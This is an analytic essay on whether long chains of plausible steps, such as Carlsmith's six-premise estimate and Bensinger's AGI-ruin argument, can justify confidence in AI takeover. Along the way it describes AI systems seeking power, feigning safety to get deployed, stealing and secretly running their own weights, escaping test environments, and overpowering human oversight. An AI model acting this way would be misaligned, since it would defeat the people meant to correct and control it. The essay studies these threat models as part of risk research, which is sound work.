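# The "How to Draw an Owl" problem: whether long chains of plausible steps can support confident predictions about advanced AI

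## The owl drawing and the question it raises about AI

Some researchers argue that people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and that the loss could be permanent or even cause human extinction. Nothing like this has happened before, so the case for expecting it has to rely on an argument that starts from today's AI systems and depends on several claims about what developers, governments and future systems will do. The "How to Draw an Owl" problem is the question of how much confidence such an argument can support when some of its steps are missing and others are only plausible.

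The name comes from a joke drawing lesson with two steps. The first shows a few circles, and the second shows a finished owl. Both pictures are fine, but the lesson doesn't explain how to get from one to the other. People who doubt predictions of AI catastrophe often have the same complaint. They say nobody has explained how today's chatbots and software agents would lead to an AI that rules the world.

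### Misalignment, loss of control and takeover

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin them. No one intended such messages, so the chatbot counts as misaligned, but it was still far from being out of anyone's control.

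Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop important AI systems. AI takeover is a state in which people have lost control and AI systems hold decisive power over humanity. A further stage, existential catastrophe, is human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No stage automatically leads to the next, so an argument that ends in extinction must justify each one.

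Writers also disagree about what counts as losing control, so two people who both call it likely may need arguments of very different lengths. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which describes it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Even a brief loss might fit that description. Bengio and colleagues count only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) place scenarios on a scale from deviations that people can contain fairly easily to human extinction, with a large middle range of disasters that people could contain at great cost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control as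 well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it.

### Where critics find the gap

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales sketches the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover, without endorsing it. AI systems keep improving and spreading until they outnumber people and run parts of the economy and the military. Some of them pursue goals. Money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so these systems try to acquire them, which the field calls power-seeking. Nobody has yet solved the technical problem of ensuring that their goals include respect for human welfare. The systems therefore gain power and use it in ways that leave people without any.

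Many critics think something is missing here, but they locate the gap in different places. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* places it near the beginning. The essay reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human at just about everything. Collier complains that the book spends whole chapters on what a superintelligence would want and very little space on how one would come to exist. The idea of a fast takeoff, a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it, gets two sentences in the introduction.

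Others accept the early steps but doubt later ones. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes seriously the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked companies, but doubts that they are precursors to AI overthrowing governments by military force. Bales considers a still later link "comparatively neglected". Writers work hard to show that AI systems might gain vast power, then assume that humans would lose theirs. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, and that the case for expecting those is speculative.

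The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects to the last step. Kaveh says extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only "two or three vague paragraphs" on the killing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a general rule that every step in a proposed pathway needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not enough to show that it could cause extinction, because people live in widely scattered places, depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and could in some cases adapt.

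These gaps are different, so a critic who says only that "the middle is missing" hasn't given a defender anything specific to answer. Sometimes the defender has an answer. Collier grants that Yudkowsky and Soares have made a cogent case elsewhere, at enormous length, so their other writing may supply what the book leaves out. Yudkowsky also replied to an earlier version of the review that the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. If he is right, Collier found an omission in the book but not a missing step in its argument. Collier disagrees, arguing that if AI improves continuously, people get more than one try at making it safe and can learn from the failures, which makes it hard to believe that disaster is certain. That seems a good reply to the claim of certainty, but disaster could still be possible, or even fairly likely, in a world where people get several tries.

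### Missing steps and too many steps

People who bring up the owl often have one of two objections in mind, and they often run the two together.

One is that steps are missing. Suppose a man buys a spade and announces that his garden will have a swimming pool by August. The spade is a sensible purchase, but he has said nothing about the lining, the plumbing or the permit. He may have good answers, but until he gives them, his neighbours have no reason to expect a pool.

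The other objection is that no step is missing, but there are too many steps to support a confident prediction. Suppose a traveller has to take a bus, two trains, a flight and a ferry, with a tight connection each time. She has checked every timetable, and each leg runs on time nine days in ten. If delays on different legs are independent, the whole journey works on about six days in ten, so she would be unwise to promise anyone that she will arrive on time.

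The two complaints need opposite fixes. The man with the spade should say more. The traveller has already described every step, and adding detail (the ferry could be full, the second train leaves from another station) will mostly reveal more ways she could get stuck. An author who answers the first complaint by filling in the missing steps can therefore become open to the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book drew opposite criticisms. Collier wanted more explanation of how superintelligence arrives. The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, thought too much happened in the story told in the book's middle chapters, which the book offers only as an example of how a takeover might go. The story depends on a newly invented technique that lets one AI leap ahead, followed by a series of twists, each of which gives readers another chance to stop believing it. Alexander also thinks the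 drama was unnecessary, since companies and governments might gradually hand the economy over to AI because doing so is profitable.

Alexander gives a fair statement of the too-many-steps objection as well. Smarter-than-human AI may take a long time to build, then a long time to spread through the economy, then a long time to overcome the advantages that humans start with. Put some probability on each delay and the danger may turn out to be a century away, by which time people may know how to deal with it. Alexander calls this a reasonable answer and still rejects it, on the ground that it is hard to choose numbers that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within a decade. That is a judgement about where the numbers will come out, and a reader who would choose other numbers need not share it. (Multiplying can go wrong in the sceptic's favour too; Yudkowsky calls one way of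 doing so the multiple-stage fallacy.)

### Credences and the shape of an argument

We need a few terms from probability to go beyond "too many" and "too vague". A credence is how likely a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the bus will be on time expects it to be late about one day in ten.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. The traveller needs to know the chance that she catches the first train *given that* the bus was on time, which can be quite different from her overall chance of catching it. Snow delays buses and trains together, so a bus that runs on time is also a sign that the trains are running. Steps in an argument about AI are related in the same way, since whatever makes one of them true may make the next more or less likely.

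A conjunctive argument reaches its conclusion only if every one of several claims is true. The traveller's journey has this shape. A disjunctive argument needs only one of its claims to be true, as when someone tries to reach a friend by phone, by email and through a neighbour. The wiki entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contains the two rules that matter most. If a disaster requires conditions A and B together, it can be no more probable than the less probable of the two. If either condition is enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the more probable one. In symbols:

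P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

P(A or B) ≥ the larger of P(A) and P(B)

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has made the case for AI catastrophe with six conditions that must all hold, and Soares has made it with several routes that could each lead there. The same entry treats both as simplifications, since real disasters usually mix the two. People might lose control because a misaligned system appears *and* oversight fails to catch it, *or* because they hand over so many decisions that no one can take them back.

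If catastrophe requires six things to all happen, it is avoided if any one of them doesn't. This strengthens the case for optimism, but only if there is no other route to catastrophe.

### Possible, worth acting on, nearly certain

How much a missing middle matters depends on what someone is trying to show.

To show that AI takeover is *possible*, one only has to describe a route to it in which no step conflicts with what people know. The route can be very improbable and sketchy in places. The owl complaint has the least force against this claim, because a pupil who sees the circles and the owl can reasonably believe that some sequence of pencil strokes connects them. But the claim is very weak, since almost anything is possible in this sense.

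Whether the danger is worth acting on depends on more than its probability. A precaution that costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by d pays for itself on average when d × L is greater than C. For example, a 20-pound smoke alarm that cuts the chance of losing a 200,000-pound house by one in a thousand saves 200 pounds on average, so the owner should buy it even while fully expecting that the house will never burn down.

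Many worried people in AI are in the house owner's position. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A 12% chance, for example, is alarming, but someone who believed it would still expect humanity to survive the decade. Showing that the disaster will probably not happen is not enough to rebut such a person, because they already think so.

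A problem with the weighing rule is that a large enough L makes almost any d look sufficient. If the loss is the whole human future, a story with a one-in-a-billion chance of being true would seem to justify enormous sacrifices. Alexander notes that advocates of many causes, from falling sperm counts to dying insects, can say that even a 5–10% risk should change everything, and a society that believed them all would lurch from one emergency to the next. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. But waiting for firmer proof also left countries unprepared for COVID-19. So the steps need some support of their own before the size of the stakes can justify acting on them.

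Some of that support exists for AI. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. That rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. The studies found some signs of most of these properties, but in artificial settings that may reveal little about real use. The systems studied also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced a good deal since. Uuk and colleagues recommend sustained investment in better testing rather than dismissal or alarm. Weak evidence of a very large loss seems enough to justify that investment.

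More demanding measures require a higher probability of disaster, and they also require a more detailed account of the steps leading to it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier points out that this proposal rests on particular beliefs about how the danger arrives, for instance that it will come from a single superintelligence that other systems cannot monitor or counter. Someone who expects many competing AIs to grow more dangerous over several years could assign the same overall probability to disaster and want quite different policies.

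The owl complaint is strongest against the claim that disaster is *nearly certain*. Alexander guesses that MIRI's credence in AI wiping out humanity is around 95–99%. By the first rule above, a single conjunctive argument can support a probability of 0.95 only if every step in it has a probability of at least 0.95. A step that nobody has explained will rarely deserve that much, so near-certainty usually requires either a general reason to think that something will fill the gap or other routes to disaster that do not need the step.

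The owl problem applies equally to people who are nearly certain that nothing will go wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts who find catastrophe implausible expect monitoring to identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. This prediction can also leave out the steps in between, as the owl drawing does. Someone has to notice the warning, take it seriously, persuade whoever has the authority to act, and get them to accept the cost of switching off a profitable system. The shutdown then has to work. All of that may happen, but a person who is 99% confident of safety and relies on monitoring alone must consider each of those steps at least 99% likely.

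## Writing the argument out as numbered steps

A critic and a defender can argue about whether an argument is missing its middle steps without noticing that they have different arguments in mind. Writing the steps down helps, and the reader has to do it if the author hasn't.

The first task is to state the outcome and give it a date. For the man with the spade, the claim to test is that by 31 August his garden will contain a pool he can swim in, rather than just that he will "have a pool". The next task is to list what has to happen: he gets the permit, someone digs the hole, someone lines it and connects the pump, and someone fills it. The necessary items are then marked. He may plan to dig the hole himself, but a hired digger would do as well, so digging it himself is optional, and his neighbours shouldn't lose much confidence if they hear that he has a bad back. The last task is to write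 the assumptions behind each item beside it. The plumber will probably finish by the end of August if the hole is ready in June, but probably won't if it is ready on 28 August.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith did all of this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The outcome is an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He chose 2070 as the date, as a reminder that he and many of his readers should live to see the claims confirmed or refuted.

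The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). The table gives his premises in shortened form. The last column, which is not in his report, shows the running product of the credences.

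| | By 2070 | Credence, if all earlier premises hold | Chance that every premise so far holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
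| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a high impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each number. The 65% for premise 1 is his own forecast of AI progress, and he encourages readers to substitute their own. On premise 2, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, but assigns 20% to the possibility that collections of narrow tools do them instead.

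Premise 3 gets the longest discussion. Carlsmith thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances. But the premise concerns only the circumstances a system would actually encounter, with whatever monitoring and limits people impose, and he thinks this easier problem might not be "that hard". The premise also requires a dangerous system to look good enough to deploy. The system might do so by pretending to be safer than it is, but he considers this a fairly specific behaviour, and he expects ordinary testing to catch many problems that a system isn't actively hiding.

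Carlsmith gives premise 4 a probability of 65%. If premises 2 and 3 are both true, tempting but dangerous systems are available, and he expects the less responsible developers and users to take the risk. But he also expects smaller incidents to give warning first, and everyone involved has reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He gives premise 5 only 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from the disempowerment of humanity. He doesn't go lower because a world that has let that much damage happen is already in serious trouble. He admits he hasn't thought much about premise 6.

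Each credence assumes that all the earlier premises are true, which is easy to forget. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims. This is convenient for discussing whether they are true, and Thorstad flags the change, but anyone who multiplied probabilities for the restated premises would get a result that is far too low. On Carlsmith's figures, the unconditional chance that AI disempowers almost everyone by 2070 through this route is about 5%, which already includes the chance that someone builds the systems, deploys them and so on. A reader who answered all six questions in that way would produce the last column of the table. Multiplying those numbers gives roughly one in 40,000, because it counts the early doubts again at every later step.

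Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the argument's six premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. People might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that never looked attractive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type and would add perhaps a percentage point or two. Still, he says he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false, so for him they are close to necessary. Premises about the future can usually be no more than that.

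Carlsmith concedes that his premises are too vague for a prediction market and that more precise ones would make disagreements easier to identify. But more precise wording can also exclude scenarios that ought to count. For example, a strict reader of the trillion-dollar threshold could rule out a takeover that caused little visible damage until it was nearly complete.

### How far the estimate moved

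Carlsmith acknowledged that his 5% estimate was unstable. When he used low-end and high-end estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the six premises, so readers can't tell exactly what changed his mind. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, replacing 65% with 100% would raise the product of his original credences only to about 8%. So faster AI progress can't be the whole explanation unless it also changed his credence in a later premise or his allowance for scenarios outside the list.

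He kept the higher figure when he condensed the report for a book chapter. *Summary existential risk from power seeking AI*, a 2023 digest of that shorter version, groups the argument into three events and still gives a chance above 10% that all of them occur by 2070. His latest figure is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a November 2025 essay about his change of employer, where he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. He attaches no date or premises to this figure. He also doesn't explicitly limit it to AI systems that seek power, so it may cover more than the 2021 estimate did. He is clearly still worried, but these two figures don't show how much his view of the original argument has changed.

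Other people can put their own numbers into the same list, which is a large part of its value. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, did so without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that he had been too low on premise 4 and moved to about 4%. Shah traced the remaining gap to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and called it tiny beside the overall uncertainty. Without the list, the two men would have known only that they roughly agreed. (Superforecasters have worked through these premises too, with lower results.)

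### How large a step should be

Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises, but he could have used two or sixty. The choice can affect the answer, even though it shouldn't.

The traveller's five legs at 90% each gave her about a 59% chance of arriving on time. If she splits each leg into three parts (the driver turns up, the engine starts, the road is clear) and, out of habit, gives each part 90% as well, her estimate falls to about 21%, even though the buses are just as reliable as before. If a leg is 90% reliable and has three equally risky parts, each part should get about 97%, and people are often reluctant to write down numbers that high. Carlsmith worries about this reluctance because it would make every extra premise lower the total.

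As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises:

1. APS systems become possible and affordable (65%).
2. Dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy are much easier to build than safe ones (35%).
3. Deployed systems disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is again about 5%. This version drops the premise about strong incentives, which was one of those not necessary for the catastrophe. Dropping it lowers the middle figure from 40% in the long version to 35% here because, Carlsmith says, a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. He assumes strong incentives in 80% of the relevant cases and gives a figure of 40% for those. For the average to be 35%, the figure for the other 20% of cases must be 15%, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

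Rewriting an argument can also expose small inconsistencies. Dropping a condition can't make an outcome less likely, yet the three credences multiply to 4.55% and the six to 5.1%. Half a percentage point doesn't matter in numbers this rough, but a larger gap would suggest that the author had been thinking about the two lists differently.

Shortening an argument doesn't make it safer, though. Carlsmith warns that using very few premises can hide how many things must all be true. Even an argument with one premise ("AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070") has as many hidden steps as any other. The 20% in the short version covers three of the original premises. Someone who had seen only that version might picture one vivid takeover and answer 50%, without noticing the assumptions that earlier incidents didn't prompt an adequate response, that the damage kept growing until it was permanent, and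 that the resulting world is as bad as it sounds. When a commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* worried about the number of stages, Carlsmith granted that they could mislead but didn't think the solution was to stop breaking claims up.

He also turned the argument around and listed the ways things could go well. He gave a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are, he gave a 20% chance that strong incentives will be lacking, and so on through all six premises, for a total of about 95%. Most of his optimism in 2021 came from the first three premises, which account for 79 of the 95 percentage points and concern what happens before any deployed system has done serious damage. Only about 8 points come from the possibility that humanity suffers a trillion-dollar failure and then stops it from growing into permanent disempowerment. A reader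 reassured by the 5% is relying mainly on those first three ways out, and has reason to check whether they still believe in them.

A sensible rule is to start a new step wherever the evidence changes. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) regroups much the same argument into four blocks: some AI systems become capable enough to be dangerous, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of the misaligned ones seek power, and this leads to existential catastrophe. This grouping suits a review of evidence, because experiments on how AI systems acquire the wrong goals are largely separate from arguments about why a system with such goals would seek power. The blocks contain smaller claims, which don't all combine in the same way. Being capable enough to be dangerous requires several properties together, including the ability to pursue goals over long periods.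 A system can become misaligned either by learning a goal that its designers specified badly or by learning one that matched the intended goal in training but differs from it in use. Either route is enough, so multiplying their probabilities would wrongly treat both as necessary.

### Bensinger's five premises

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked for a canonical statement of the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) leads to ruin, "preferably laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Rob Bensinger (2023), in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, supplied one. He works at MIRI but offered the list as his own attempt. It concerns "STEM-level" AGI, which has the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

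1. Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. They won't value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill all humans.
4. If premises 1–3 hold, and if breakthroughs in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the intended aims) or in global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.
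5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

The first three steps each hold only "as a strong default" and only if there are no breakthroughs. The conclusion is that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.

Bensinger expects ruin within five years of the "invention" of STEM-level AGI, by which he means the moment when a developer correctly recognises that it could build such a system within a year. His argument sets no calendar date and doesn't address whether anyone will reach that point. A fair comparison with Carlsmith therefore requires removing Carlsmith's first premise too, which raises the 2021 estimate from 5% to about 8%. That is still far from "very likely", so the two must disagree mainly about what happens once AI has advanced, rather than about whether it will advance quickly.

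Bensinger gives no numbers either. He uses premise 4 to get from three strong defaults to a "very likely", and he considers the premise fairly obvious. But if "strong default" means 90%, and each credence assumes that the previous premises hold, the three together reach only 73%, and that is before allowing for a breakthrough. Bensinger anticipates this objection and suggests two replies. One is to stipulate that "strong default" means whatever strength makes premise 4 true, but this makes the first three premises harder to establish. The other, which seems better, is to switch to a probabilistic argument.

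Premise 5 has the opposite fault, as Bensinger acknowledges. It predicts no breakthroughs at all, while the conclusion requires only that none be good enough to prevent the disaster. A real breakthrough in alignment would therefore refute premise 5 as written, but might leave the danger unchanged.

The numbered list helped strangers find gaps in the argument and describe them specifically enough to be answered. One reader commented that premise 1 moves too quickly from indifference to killing. An AI that depends on human industry for its electricity and spare parts has a reason to keep people alive until it is confident it can replace everything they do for it, and premise 1 omits that step. The same reader complained that premise 3 treats two very different abilities as one: understanding one's situation and being able to kill everybody.

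Bensinger himself warns against taking the format too literally. He says that people expect ruin because many lines of evidence have shifted their view, and that different observations matter most to different people. So someone who expects ruin and gives up one premise may not change their mind by much. That is reasonable if the other evidence supports the conclusion without that premise, but they should then be able to write out that version of the argument too.

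### Luuk's chain for a fast takeoff

Carlsmith covers the whole passage from serious damage to permanent disempowerment with a single premise at 40%. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, divides similar territory much more finely, though for a narrower outcome. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, asks what it would take for a superintelligent agent to gain "catastrophic supremacy" fast, where each fast step takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks. There are six conditions:

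- **T1.** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2.** It already has the knowledge it would need, or it doesn't.
- **T3.** If it doesn't, it acquires that knowledge quickly or slowly.
- **T4.** It turns the knowledge into control over critical systems, quickly or slowly.
- **T5.** With enough knowledge and control, it is capable of catastrophe.
- **T6.** It misuses that capability quickly, eventually or never.

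The argument Luuk calls a conjunction contains an either/or condition. A fast catastrophe follows if T1 and T5 hold, T4 and T6 go the fast way, and the agent either has the knowledge at the start or acquires it quickly. Luuk assigns no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. If there is a 30% chance that the agent starts with enough knowledge and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that it learns the rest quickly, the chance of meeting the either/or condition is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. Someone who multiplied straight down the list of six conditions might use only 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, which omits the case where the agent starts with enough knowledge.

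Counting an argument's numbered steps is a poor way to judge how uncertain it is. Two of the six steps here add no uncertainty. T2 can't fail, because the agent either has the knowledge or lacks it. T5 holds by assumption, since Luuk's model treats the capability as present as soon as knowledge and control are. The open questions are whether the agent exists, whether it has or quickly gets the knowledge, whether it quickly gets control, and whether it then does harm.

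Luuk uses the chain to argue against one link. If the missing knowledge concerns the physical world, the agent has to run experiments, and intelligence doesn't make cells grow or materials age faster. In Luuk's simulation, even an agent that always picked the most promising test took about 95 times as long in a "physical" setting as in a "digital" one, where each test took a hundredth of the time. But the simulation assumes that intelligence can't shorten a test, so it shows what follows from that assumption and isn't evidence for it. Luuk accepts that purely digital routes could be fast. He also describes the chain as sufficient but not necessary, because a catastrophe could come more slowly or by accident. Refuting the T3 link would therefore rule out one fast route but not the slower ones.

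### The same ground, divided three ways

| | Carlsmith | Bensinger | Luuk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Permanent disempowerment that amounts to existential catastrophe | Death of all humans | Catastrophic supremacy of an AI agent |
| Time limit | 2070 | Five years from the invention of STEM-level AGI | Minutes to weeks for each fast step |
| Someone builds the AI | Premises 1 and 2 | Assumed | T1 |
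| Its aims are dangerous | Premises 3 and 4 | Premises 1, 2 and 5 | T6 |
| It gains enough power | Premises 4 and 5 | Premise 3 | T2 to T5 |
| Probabilities | One per premise | "Very likely" | None |

Each author gives the most steps to the part that interests him and compresses the rest. Bensinger devotes most of his list to why an AI would have deadly aims and why nobody will fix them in time. Luuk puts that whole question into T6 and uses four conditions to cover how the agent would gain power. A reader who saw only one list could easily mistake the author's interests for the most uncertain parts of the argument.

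Comparing the lists also makes it easier to see which argument each critic is addressing. Bensinger and Luuk both start from a very capable AI, so neither explains how superintelligence would come to exist, which is Collier's question. Carlsmith's first premise comes closest to covering it, although APS systems need not be superintelligent. Steckler's doubt that hacking leads to overthrowing governments concerns the step from Carlsmith's premise 4 to his premise 5. The link Bales considers neglected, from AI systems gaining power to humans losing theirs, is also within premise 5.

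Kaveh objects that nobody explains how the killing would work. This doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, because Carlsmith counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. It does apply to Bensinger's, whose third premise requires early systems that can kill all humans. Bensinger links to several shorter pieces in support of that premise, but says that MIRI has never written a canonical argument for expecting such systems to be so powerful.

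## Deciding which missing steps must be filled in

Nobody writes out every step of an argument, because the job would never end. A list like Carlsmith's or Bensinger's always has gaps, and the reader has to decide which of them matter.

### Missing details and missing mechanisms

The man with the spade hasn't said which plumber will connect his pump. Any of the dozen in town could do it, so his neighbours shouldn't doubt that he'll get his pool just because he can't name one. Now suppose his garden is a roof terrace on the sixth floor, and his neighbours can't think of any way to put a pool there. The roof may turn out to be strong enough, but they have no reason to expect a pool until he explains how he'll build it.

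In the plumber case, only a detail is missing, because several adequate means exist and nobody knows which one the man will use. That should hardly lower anyone's confidence in the conclusion. In the roof case, a mechanism is missing, because nobody has shown that any adequate means exists. This should usually lower confidence a lot, though it doesn't prove the conclusion false, since people have often done things that others thought impossible.

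Much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe is about which kind of gap the arguments contain. In objecting to the account of how AI would kill people, Kaveh treats the gap as a missing mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is more like the gap in the plumber example, and they have a general argument for this view.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. They couldn't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions will become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will achieve its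 goals.

Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap in ratings / 400))

Magnus Carlsen, the top human chess player, has had a rating of 2853, and one estimate for Stockfish 14 is 3549. Under the Elo formula, that 696-point gap means Carlsen could expect to score about 1.8 points in a hundred games, with a draw counting as half a point. The formula is crude for gaps this large, but using it doesn't require predicting any moves.

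Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is an odd state of mind. A club player might imagine a game against Stockfish, using the moves he expects it to make, and see himself winning. He should still bet on Stockfish. When it makes a move that looks like a blunder, he should suspect that he has missed something.

Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger quotes in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), noticed the same pattern in a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. The interviewer kept asking for predictions about the path to disaster, but Yudkowsky thinks most paths lead there, so his reasoning gives little basis for predicting which one the world will take. Rabuck thought each man saw the other as making the extraordinary claim, because the interviewer saw human extinction as the end of a long chain that could break anywhere, while Yudkowsky saw human survival that way.

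The chess forecast is safe because of three features of chess. One is Stockfish's large advantage at the game. The advantage doesn't have to be complete. Stockfish still beats everyone even though, as *Generalisation isn't actually that important* mentions, it mistakes some drawn positions for wins.

Chess also offers many ways to win, unlike noughts and crosses, where a child who has learned to play properly can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Even in chess, no player can checkmate a lone king with only a king and bishop.

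The third feature is that the losing side can't leave the game. A player has to move on his turn, and the rules don't let him add a second queen, ask another program for help or turn off the computer.

### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is the main attempt to predict the outcome of advanced AI without predicting the steps that lead to it. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the book's argument. Engineers "grow" a modern AI system rather than design it line by line. An automatic process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that the chess program Stockfish "wants" to keep its queen. But the system may not want what its trainers intended,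 just as evolution favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would probably have strange aims and little use for humans. They compare humanity in a fight against it to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

The claim is conditional. As Adler notes in a review of the book, superintelligence won't kill anyone if AI progress stops short of it. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the supplement, also denies that the book's title expresses "complete certitude", though it says everyone dying is overwhelmingly more likely.

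Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of its own weights, runs the copy in secret, starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. Kraus treats each obstacle in the story as a chance for people to do better. Sable might have struggled to hide its aims if researchers had taken the warning signs seriously, or to steal its weights if the company had tightened its security.

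One reply to this criticism is that finding a flaw in one line of play doesn't show that Stockfish will lose, because Stockfish would have played something else. That is a good reply if the contest between humans and a superintelligence resembles chess in the three ways that matter.

### Whether the advantage would be large enough

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He listed many things that have to go right for people to survive. There has to be a way to use AI that prevents disaster, researchers have to solve alignment well enough and in time, and the first organisation to build AGI has to recognise a real solution and avoid leaking the technology.

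A commenter who writes as titotal objected that the list left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which Soares seemed to take as nearly 100% certain. titotal added that an AI could do things its makers don't want without causing extinction.

The omission greatly affects the total. Suppose there is a 95% chance that people fail to align the first very capable systems. If at least one of those systems is then certain to defeat humanity, the chance of ruin is 95%. If the chance that at least one of them does is only 50%, the total falls to about 48%.

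Bensinger replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He argued that evolution never selected human brains for science, and that they are visibly limited as a result. The average person can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, while an AI might hold a hundred mathematical structures in mind at once and see connections that no group of separate people would find. His main example was the board game Go. Only about a year passed between the first time a program beat a professional and the last time a professional beat the best program. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed what people had learned in 2,500 years of study after playing against itself for about 72 hours. Bensinger called this a strong hint rather than proof that the same would happen in science.

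His reply is a decent argument for the first condition. He strengthened it in 2023 by pointing out that an AI wouldn't need every advantage. Speed, mathematical ability or the capacity to run on more hardware might be enough on its own to put it far ahead of human scientists.

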